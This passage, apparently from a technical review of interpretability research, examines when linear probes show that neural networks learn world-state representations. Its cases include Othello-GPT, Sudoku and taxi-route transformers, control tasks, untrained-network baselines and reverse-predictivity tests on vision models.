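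In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend this to hidden variables. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a language model's representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts behind the text. (*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives an earlier derivation that also equates the softmax with Bayes' rule.) But their theorem assumes that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts, while the belief-state experiments mostly study cases where considerable uncertainty remains. The theorem therefore neither contradicts nor explains those experiments' results.

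*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes another possible code. The networks had to infer a hidden cause from two effects, each of which matched it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. They had one coordinate for the direction of the evidence and used the final normalisation step to account for how many effects they had seen, whereas an ideal observer would add up log-odds. The approximately correct probability appeared only after the normalisation step.

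Both codes may be present in one network. Balcells and colleagues could read the log-probabilities of the next token from the activations about as well as the beliefs, and sometimes better. For two of their four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did, so neither can fully explain the probe's success. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the models compute the belief first and then use it to compute the log-probabilities. Consistent with this order, changing the belief also changed the log-probabilities in later layers in most models.

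A good linear fit doesn't show which coordinates a network uses. Suppose an activation stores only the log-odds of a two-state belief, and the log-odds are spread evenly over the range where the probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. A linear probe for the probability would still have an R² of 0.99. If the probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.999, the R² would be 0.92.

The additive formula for attention doesn't settle whether the activations encode probabilities or their logarithms either, because small changes in the two are proportional near an even belief. The two codes differ most when the observer is nearly certain. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 is a small change in probability, but it raises the log-odds as much as going from 0.5 to 0.91. Measuring how far the activations move between such beliefs would therefore distinguish the codes better than an R² averaged over all inputs.

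## Do these explanations carry over to trained transformers?

Most of the networks in the belief-state experiments were trained transformers, but the theorems about reservoirs concern recurrent networks with random, fixed weights. The two differ in how they get their weights, how they remember and how they compute:

| | Reservoir | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Random, apart from the readout | All fitted to predict the next token |
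| Memory | Old inputs survive only in the network's state, where they fade | Attention can fetch any token in the context at full strength, and none outside it |
| Computation | The same update at every step, without limit | A fixed number of layers, each with its own weights |

### Which theorems apply

Some earlier results, such as the data processing inequality and the counting argument that caps the sum of a probe's R² values, hold for any network that turns inputs into vectors. They limit what a probe can decode, but they don't explain why it can decode anything.

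The random-feature results can apply to a wide transformer before training, but not after. Their proofs assume that the features are drawn independently of the data, and training violates this assumption by fitting the features to the data.

A transformer has the echo state property whatever its weights are, because it has no starting state and tokens outside the context have no effect. If the world is deterministic and reversible, its present state determines every observation in a full context window, and therefore determines the activation at the last position. This is the counterpart of generalized synchronization. Takens' theorem also applies directly to the input if the context holds enough real-valued readings.

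The reservoir theorems show the stronger result that a single network state can be enough to tell all world states apart. Their proofs assume that the update is linear or has the form σ(Ax + Cz + b), and neither form includes attention. The theorems are therefore only an analogy for the activation at one position of a transformer.

The analogy is weaker still for text and board games. Tokens are discrete, so a continuous world can change slightly without changing any token, and no function of the tokens can be one-to-one with the world state. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The activation depends on the moves, so it need not be a function of the board.

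### Random transformers with trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested what a transformer can do with random middle layers. They froze the attention modules and MLPs of two-layer transformers with a width of 1,024. They trained only the embedding, which turns tokens and positions into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns the final activation into next-token scores. Training the unembedding alone makes the network a reservoir, as they point out. The median accuracies over ten random networks were:

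| Task | Unembedding only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding modulo 199 (new pairs) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

On modular addition, the reservoir version classified 47.9% of its training pairs correctly but performed at chance on new ones. It had fitted labels without learning a rule, as Cover's theorem would lead us to expect from a high-dimensional feature map.

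So the random layers could do these computations, but only for inputs in a suitable form. The trained embeddings placed the 199 numbers on circles, where addition becomes rotation, just as embeddings in fully trained networks do. Zhong and Andreas call this "subspace selection", because training moves the activations into a low-dimensional subspace where the random layers already compute the right function. This only works if the network is wide. At a width of 16, the random transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained one scored 97.2%. Random transformers are also poor at memorising arbitrary facts. At a width of 128, the random transformer learned 4.5% of the associations in a memorisation task, while the fully trained one learned 80.5%.

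These experiments tested the models' outputs and did not probe for a world state. Still, they suggest that much of a trained transformer's orderly geometry may come from its embeddings, and that a random transformer with random embeddings is a poor guide to what the architecture can do.

### Do linear interfaces force linear features?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (February 2026), Saurez, Lee and Har argue that the architecture itself explains linear decodability. A transformer passes information through linear maps at two kinds of place, which they call linear interfaces. These are the unembedding and the part of attention where fixed matrices copy information from one position to another once the attention weights are set.

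Their theorem concerns features, where a feature f gives each context c a value, such as whether the text is about France. They call a feature communicable if at least two contexts share a value and if there are weights φ such that

φᵀWh(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where W is the linear interface, h(c) the activation and g some function. The theorem states that the part of h(c) relevant to f lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts. To prove it, set w = Wᵀφ. Then w·h(c) = g(f(c)), so two contexts with the same value of f can differ only in directions orthogonal to w.

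But w is the weight vector of a linear probe that reads g(f(c)) without error. The definition of a communicable feature already assumes linear decodability, so the theorem can't explain it. The definition also assumes that one fixed direction works everywhere, because it says "for every context". As written, it even admits every feature that two contexts share, since φ = 0 and g = 0 satisfy the equation. And w is a direction for reading the feature, but nothing in the proof shows that activations move along w when the feature changes.

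A network with linear interfaces doesn't have to store everything it uses in linear form, either. Attention can copy a nonlinear code unchanged, and an MLP at the destination can decode it. For example, attention could copy cos θ and sin θ from the dial, and the MLP could compute sin 2θ from them. Saurez and colleagues note that features which act through nonlinear gating, such as the choice of where to attend, may not fit the theorem.

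The paper also trains a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. A separate linear probe learned to read the answer from the same activations, without affecting the network's training. The MLP head reached about 95% validation accuracy, but the linear probe reached only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle. The linear probe also succeeded in those runs, and only in those.

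The result shows that a network with a nonlinear readout can store its answer in a form that a linear probe mostly misses. In a normal transformer, the answer has to be linearly decodable, because the linear unembedding is itself a linear probe for it. If the network answers correctly 95% of the time through such a head, its answer is linearly decodable with 95% accuracy. The test didn't include the variables that most need explaining, which are those the network never outputs, such as the state of each board square in a middle layer.

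Saurez and colleagues also derive the prediction that a word's own activation supplies the direction for the matching concept. They used the directions from words like "France" to classify phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With the best attention head in LLaMA3-8B, accuracy was 84% for six classes of animals and 83% for five countries. In GPT-2 Small, which has the same linear interfaces, accuracy was 25% and 38%, compared with 17% and 20% for guessing. GPT-2 Small may not identify what the phrases refer to, so its scores don't contradict the theorem, but they show that linear interfaces alone don't produce such directions.

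### The residual stream is a sum, not a linear function

If we add a vector to the residual stream at one layer, the later layers' contributions also change, and they change nonlinearly. John Hewitt makes this point in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. People sometimes infer linearity because each layer adds its output to a running sum, and he objects to that inference.

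Suppose the stream is a single number h, and the next layer adds ReLU(h). If h = 1, the result is 2. Raising h by 2 gives 6, while lowering it by 2 gives −1, so two edits of equal size change the result by 4 and by −3.

Hewitt points out that a network without a residual stream is also "linear" in this sense, as a sum of layer outputs with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on all others. He accepts that the log-probabilities of the next token are linear in the last layer's activation, up to a shared constant. He also thinks residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information, but that would be a fact about training, which researchers would have to establish by experiment.

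### Gradient descent and the training objective

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) attributes linear features to the next-token objective together with the implicit bias of gradient descent. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and the implicit bias is gradient descent's tendency to reach some of them rather than others. For example, when a linear classifier can separate its training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. Equivalently, this direction needs the smallest weights for a given margin.

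A small example shows how a preference for small weights can produce linear features. Four contexts differ in two properties, A and B, each +1 or −1. One output score must have the sign of A and another the sign of B, and both must be at least 1 in size. Each score is the inner product of an output vector and the context's activation, and we may choose all these vectors freely. The choice with the smallest total squared length is, up to a rotation, the activation

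h = (A, B)/√2.

In that case, changing A moves the activation by the same vector whatever B is. A more irregular arrangement could also produce the right signs, but it would need longer vectors.

Now suppose the second score must instead be positive when A and B agree and negative when they differ. The smallest solution becomes (A, AB)/√2. A linear probe for B then has an R² of 0, although B can be recovered exactly from the activation. In this example, the required outputs determine which variables become linearly decodable.

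The example assumes that activations can be chosen freely, but real networks have to compute them from the input. It also covers only variables that directly set an output score. We can't tell from the modular-division test whether the architecture or gradient descent matters more, because replacing the linear head with an MLP changes both the architecture and the function that gradient descent minimises.

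*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) suggests a simpler reason why variables in the middle layers may be linearly decodable. Each neuron in an MLP starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation, so a matrix multiplication can give every neuron its own selection of linear features. A nonlinear code would need extra computation first. The paper offers this only as a possible reason and leaves a complete explanation to future work.

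### Othello-GPT and the choice of variable

The best-known example of a linear world state, the Othello board, at first appeared to be nonlinear. In Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between a newly placed disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can affect discs far away, and a disc may change colour many times.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of moves, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games with one particular opening move, of the four possible.

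They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rates across the layers were:

| Probe | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. One that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, so the linear probe had learned little about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

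Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by color. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

Each label is the other multiplied by a sign for whose turn it is. Let s be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black when st = +1 and white when st = −1. If the network stores s and t linearly, no linear probe on them can compute st, but two ReLU units can, as in the example with two hidden units. A nonlinear probe with a ReLU hidden layer could therefore compute the colour from two linear features.

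The rule for legal moves is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", so these labels suit the network's task better than "black" and "white". Nanda and colleagues take their result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". A failed linear probe shows only that the chosen variable isn't linearly decodable. A closely related variable may be, and we can't test every possible variable.

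However, their baseline, a linear probe on a random network, scored a puzzlingly low 34% to 37%, while Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71% to 73%. The labels differ, but a probe could do better than 37% by always answering "empty", so the low score probably reflects a badly fitted probe.

*How High Is 0.6?* provides another baseline, which uses the moves instead of a network. Its predictors receive the player and time of each move but don't compute which discs have changed colour. When the labels are "black" and "white", they reach 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for the linear probe, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks colour changes. When the labels are "mine" and "yours", predictors with the same information reach 81%, while the linear probe reaches 99%.

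### How the network computes the board

A recurrent network could update the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game, but Othello-GPT has eight. They traced parts of the method it uses instead.

Empty squares are easy to find because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Heads in the first attention module copy the played moves to later positions. A linear probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% right after it. Some heads attend only to "my" moves and others only to "yours", alternating between even and odd positions. The network also has a linear direction that represents whether the latest move flipped a given disc.

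The network can find legal moves without first computing the complete board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty.

### Editing the board

Both teams tested whether the network uses the board state that their probes decode. They edited the activations to change one square of that board, then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board. The error is the number of illegal moves predicted plus the number of legal moves missed.

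Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the last move until their nonlinear probe reported the new board. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Nanda and colleagues simply added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. Their average errors were:

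| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent on nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues also edited the activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach, and the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A stored list of familiar positions couldn't explain this, so it is good evidence that the network computes its moves from the edited squares. In the second half of the game, adding linear directions still reduced the error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network keeps using the board even when it has other ways to find a legal move. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only if they edited enough layers.

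Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network on five million games and tried less tidy edits:

- **One square.** Editing a single layer often worked almost perfectly. In one case, though, changing the corner disc A1 also changed its neighbour B2, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped.
- **The whole board.** Baldwin used the pseudo-inverse of the probe's weight matrix to build an activation for a different board, and replaced the entire residual stream with it. The network still mostly separated legal from illegal moves. Over about 28,000 tests, this worked best at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6.
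- **Whose turn it is.** A linear probe read the next player with over 99% accuracy. Reversing this variable after layer 1 led the later layers to compute a different board, with some mistakes.
- **A player's habits.** Baldwin trained another network on games whose players each favoured one corner. A probe identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy, but steering could not fully reverse the preference. Strong edits made all moves about equally likely. A probe on the original network, which had never seen such players, already reached 93%, so most of the information was available from the board alone.

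### Later studies of Othello

Linear representations of the board have been found in several networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found one even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of the rules, and linear probes could still read "mine", "yours" and "empty" for each variant, though less well than in networks trained on one game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. The directions for different squares and colours may also be related, since *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats each direction as a combination of two separate concepts, square and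 colour.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked at the rules instead of the board. Linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and moving out of turn. They left testing whether the network uses these directions to future work. They also cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. So a probe can read the board accurately even from a network that responds differently to identical boards.

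### Sudoku and a map of Manhattan

A Sudoku puzzle shows how much the choice of variable matters when there are more than two candidates. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps that a program takes to solve puzzles. It filled in 98.4% of cells correctly. They fitted linear probes for three descriptions of the starting grid:

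| Variable | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which digit is in a given cell | about 80% |
| Which digits could still go in a given cell | 100% |
| Whether a digit is already in a given row, column or box | 100% |

The last two are closely related. Let r, c and b be 1 if a given digit is already in the cell's row, column and box respectively, and 0 otherwise. The digit can go in an empty cell exactly when r + c + b = 0, which a linear classifier can test. But these variables don't determine which digit a filled cell contains, since a digit can be in the row, column and box without being in that cell. Storing the cell's content at the last position would also add little, because attention can look up the original clue.

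To test whether the network uses the rows, columns and boxes, Kniazev and Fijalkow took the state just before a digit was placed and set its components along the three probe directions to their values after the placement. This changed the top prediction in 99% of cases. With edits at layers 3 and 4, about three quarters of the new predictions were legal on the original grid, so the edit mostly redirected the network instead of just disrupting it.

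*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a much larger state, in a 48-layer transformer that an earlier team had trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. That team had reconstructed a map from the network's outputs, found streets on it that don't exist, and concluded that the network hadn't learned the real map. Beckmann and colleagues found directions in the network's activations for 4,516 intersections. At layer 18, these directions identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

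The residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so the directions for the 4,516 intersections must overlap, which is called superposition. If the taxi visited all intersections equally often, the counting argument would limit the average R² for predicting each intersection's yes-or-no value to 1,600/4,516, or about 0.35. Decoding still works because the taxi is at only one intersection at a time, so the correct intersection only has to score higher than the others, even if its score isn't exactly 1.

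The overlap explains many of the network's mistakes. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the taxi's position weakens, and interference from other intersections leads to illegal moves. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made these moves much less likely. Beckmann and colleagues also changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its goal. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then output the move to the goal in at least one case. This shows that the network can use the encoded position, but one success per intersection is a lenient criterion.

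### Circles and magnitudes

Some variables in a trained network have no direction of their own. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months on circles. No single direction on the circle of days corresponds to "later in the week".

The taxi network also represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination as a circle, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted routes into 16 groups by this direction, averaged the activations in each group, and used the differences between the averages to find a plane that contains the circle. Reading the direction to the goal from this plane gave a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the taxi still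 made legal moves but rarely reached distant goals. So steering can work on a circular variable if the edit uses both coordinates of the plane.

Codes stored by magnitude are harder for linear probes. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of tokens, and found that some small ones stored the tokens at different scales instead of in different directions. A simplified version stores three signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, in one number:

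h = x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.01·x3.

The sign of h gives x1. Subtracting x1 leaves a number whose sign gives x2, and one more subtraction gives x3. The single number h therefore encodes all three values, but a linear probe has an R² of 0.99 for x1, about 0.01 for x2 and 0.0001 for x3. A steering vector that changes x2 has to point up or down depending on x2's current value, and an edit only 10% too large can change x3 as well.

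Most transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to an attention module or MLP, which makes a code based on overall length harder to use. The rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the entries, so it doesn't rule out codes that depend on those relative sizes. It can also be part of a nonlinear code, as in the small transformers that Mohammadpour and Franke studied.

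## How can learned linear structure be told from a merely rich representation?

A linear probe can succeed because training arranged the activations around a variable, or because the activations contain so many functions of the input that some weighted sum of them matches the variable. Researchers have long used controls to rule out some of the less interesting explanations for a high score. In October 2026, Kutluozen and colleagues added three tests that examine the activations as a whole instead of the probe.

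### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent layers, for the part of speech of each word. As a control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it for all occurrences of that word, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones:

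| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe did only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points better on random tags. Most of its extra capacity therefore went into memorising. Smaller hidden layers, stronger weight penalties and fewer training examples could all make probes more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

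*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for them is a pure memoriser. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which accounts for the probe's complexity without a control task.

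World states pose a more basic problem for control tasks, which need items that recur, such as words. If every image or board position is new, no probe can predict its random label, so any probe on any network will look perfectly selective, even a linear probe on random features.

An untrained network is a better control for that case. Hewitt and Liang also probed untrained recurrent layers on top of ELMo's word vectors. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, close to its 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words. But a selectivity of 20.6 would look reasonable on its own, so a selective probe isn't evidence of training.

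In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that designs molecules step by step. Linear probes could read chemical properties from its activations, but they did essentially as well on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. For drug-likeness, the difference was 0.005. In this case, nearly all the information the probes read came from the description of the atoms and the way the architecture combined it, rather than from training.

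*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a randomised network should be the standard baseline for interpretability results in general, because an effect can be large compared with chance and still be no larger than in a random network. It also suggests more specific controls, such as randomising one block of layers at a time or using a partly trained network.

If a probe predicts a variable better from a trained network's activations than from those of its untrained copy, training has made the variable easier to read. The variable could still occupy a tiny part of the activations, while the rest is organised differently.

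### A linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger condition than linear decodability. Let z(x) be the world-state variables for input x, and let z̃(x) be the same variables after a linear change that makes them uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. A network implements a linear world model of z with residual level σ² if its activations have the form

h(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x),

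where μ is a constant vector, the residual ε is uncorrelated with z̃, and

E‖ε(x)‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖².

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the variance that the variables contribute linearly to the activations. The residual contains everything else, including nonlinear functions of the same variables. So σ² limits the ratio of the residual variance to the variance linear in z.

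Any network meets this definition if σ² is large enough, so linear structure in this sense is a matter of degree. At σ² = 0, the activations are exactly a linear function of the world state plus a constant. Linear decodability is a much weaker condition, because a probe can ignore the residual however large it is.

### Predicting the activations from the world

The most direct test is to run the regression backwards. Instead of predicting the variables from the activations, one predicts every entry of the activation from the variables:

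R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − W_rev z − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

W_rev and μ are now the values that minimise the error. This measure, reverse predictivity, takes its name from *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which compared artificial networks with monkeys' visual cortex. Mappings between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions, unlike mappings between monkeys and networks.

For the smallest σ² that fits the definition, R²_rev = 1/(1 + σ²). A reverse R² of 0.5 means the variables account for half the variance of the activations.

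The dial shows how far the two directions can come apart. Suppose the world state is (cos θ, sin θ), all angles are equally likely, and the activation has 20 entries:

cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 10θ, sin 10θ.

A linear probe can copy the first two entries, so the forward R² is 1. But the other 18 entries are uncorrelated with cos θ and sin θ, so a linear map from the world state can't predict them at all. Since all the entries have the same variance, the reverse R² is 2/20 = 0.1. With 2,000 such entries, the reverse R² would be 0.001 and the forward R² would still be 1.

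Two variables can't always account for much of the variance even in the best case, so Kutluozen and colleagues also compute a ceiling. The prediction W_rev z varies in at most r dimensions, where r is the number of linearly independent variables. No r-dimensional subspace contains more variance than the top r principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which the activations vary most. If λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ … are the variances along these components, then

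R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ1 + … + λr) / (λ1 + … + λd).

The ratio R²_rev/C_r makes it easier to compare networks whose variance is spread over different numbers of dimensions.

### Where the variance lies, and whether the probe transfers

Spectral concentration measures whether the variables lie along the leading principal components. One takes the top r components, rescales each to a variance of 1 and computes the reverse R² for these alone. The result is the average share of each leading component that is linear in z. In the dial example, multiplying the first two entries by a constant changes the results as follows:

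| Factor on cos θ and sin θ | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |

With a factor of 2, the hand's position lies along the two leading components and reaches the ceiling, but it still leaves more than two thirds of the variance unexplained. The ratio to the ceiling therefore can't replace the reverse R².

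The third test is whether a probe fitted under one condition, such as one visual style, transfers to another with the same underlying variables. The test is needed because, when activations are rich, many weight vectors can fit the same training data, and some use features that track the variable only under the training conditions.

A linear world model with a small σ² should do well on all three tests. Kutluozen and colleagues treat them as necessary conditions, so failing rules out a linear world model of the chosen variables but passing doesn't establish one.

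### A simulation with a known answer

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two variables uniformly from a square, turned them into 256 random cosine waves, and fed the waves to networks with a ReLU hidden layer. They compared random networks with networks trained to output the two variables through a linear readout.

At widths of about 100 and above, a probe could no longer distinguish the random networks from the trained ones. But the reverse R² of the random networks levelled off near 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues expected it to approach 0 and attribute the plateau to finite width. A simpler explanation is that each added unit is, on average, as linear in the variables as the existing units, so extra width doesn't lower the reverse R².

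Training alone didn't produce a linear world model either. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was 0.78 with ordinary training and 0.99 with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step. The forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. Kutluozen and colleagues had predicted the higher reverse R². Reading a faint direction, such as the entry 0.01·x1x2, requires a large weight, and weight decay penalizes large weights, so the variables should move to directions with more variance. Because the decay applied to every weight in the network, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the readout.

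Only reverse predictivity clearly separated random from trained networks at every width. The other two tests worked less well in wide networks. Spectral concentration in the random networks rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024. In the transfer test, probes fitted near the centre of the square were used to predict the variables further out, and wide random networks performed almost as well as trained ones.

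### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested networks that others had trained on ordinary images. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and 12 numbers give their positions. The main network was DINOv3-B, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose summary activation has 768 entries.

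A linear probe recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was only 0.18, but it was 0.02 for an untrained copy. In the underwater style, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling, compared with 5% for the untrained copy. It also needed only 17 principal components to capture 90% of the variance that the positions could predict, while untrained copies needed 55 to 59.

These first results used a fixed ridge penalty, which put the untrained networks at a disadvantage because their activations have 14 to 29 times less variance. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation cut the gap in forward R² from 0.55 to 0.25. The reverse R² changed by at most 0.004, presumably because the penalty has little effect on a regression with 12 inputs and thousands of images. The following comparison uses cross-validated penalties and averages over both styles. Each cell lists the pretrained network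 first, then the untrained one. S, B and L are increasing sizes of DINOv3, CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions, and ResNet-50 is the deep image classifier that Alain and Bengio also probed.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 38% / 4% | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
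| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 31% / 4% | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 26% / 5% | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 27% / 4% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 55% / 49% | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Within the DINOv3 family, positions can be decoded more accurately from the larger models but account for a smaller share of the variance in their representations. One would expect this if larger models add features unrelated to the positions. If so, a low reverse R² in a general-purpose network is not a defect. Better forward scores in larger models also don't show that they are approaching a linear world model.

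The last column gives the correlation between a probe's predictions and the true positions when the probe was fitted in one style and tested in the other. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this transfer between styles the strongest evidence that DINOv3 has learned something about position. When they averaged DINOv3-B's activations over all parts of the image and used the fixed penalty, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained copy it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the gap between the two networks stayed about the same. But CLIP transferred hardly better than its untrained copy, and ResNet-50 transferred worse than its own.

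A correlation also doesn't measure errors in scale. Without correction, the R² across styles was −58.8, because the activations of the two styles differ in size. After the predictions were rescaled using half of the data from the new style, DINOv3-B reached an R² of 0.16 one way between the styles and 0.31 the other way, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for untrained copies. So the probe's direction partly transferred, but the probe would have been useless in the new style without new labels.

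Results on celebrity photographs were similar to those on the cartoons. With 40 yes-or-no attributes as the variables, pretrained networks reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, and untrained networks reached 7% to 11%.

### When the untrained network scores higher

On three standard sets of computer-generated images, untrained networks sometimes scored higher than pretrained ones. With images of simple three-dimensional objects, DINOv3-B and its untrained copy both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.11 for the pretrained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. Simple variables like colour and size account for most of the pixel variation in such images, so a random network that roughly preserves its input gets a high score without any training.

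Raw pixels are a useful control for the cartoon scenes too. Shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the images had a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, and reached 42% of their ceiling. DINOv3-B had a lower forward R² and reached a smaller share of its ceiling, and its reverse R² was only slightly higher. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criterion, the positions don't count as learned, because a linear function extracts them from the input. The comparison with an untrained transformer mainly shows that a random transformer scrambles the positions while a trained one keeps them accessible.

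Reverse predictivity therefore can't replace the older controls. It measures how much of the activations a variable accounts for, but determining whether training is responsible requires comparisons with the input and with an untrained network.

The result also depends on how one encodes the variables. Suppose an activation is exactly (cos θ, sin θ). If the chosen variables are cos θ and sin θ, the reverse R² is 1. If the variable is the angle itself, as a number between −π and π, the reverse R² is only 0.30 for the same network. Kutluozen and colleagues found the same sensitivity in practice. They tried three encodings for six combinations of transformer and image set. In two of the six, the choice of encoding determined whether the pretrained or the untrained network scored higher.

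### What a low score leaves open

A variable can explain little of a representation's variance and still control the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report an easy property of a list of 32 bits, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each determined one output. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. These figures are reverse R² values, which measure how well each property alone predicts the layer's activations.

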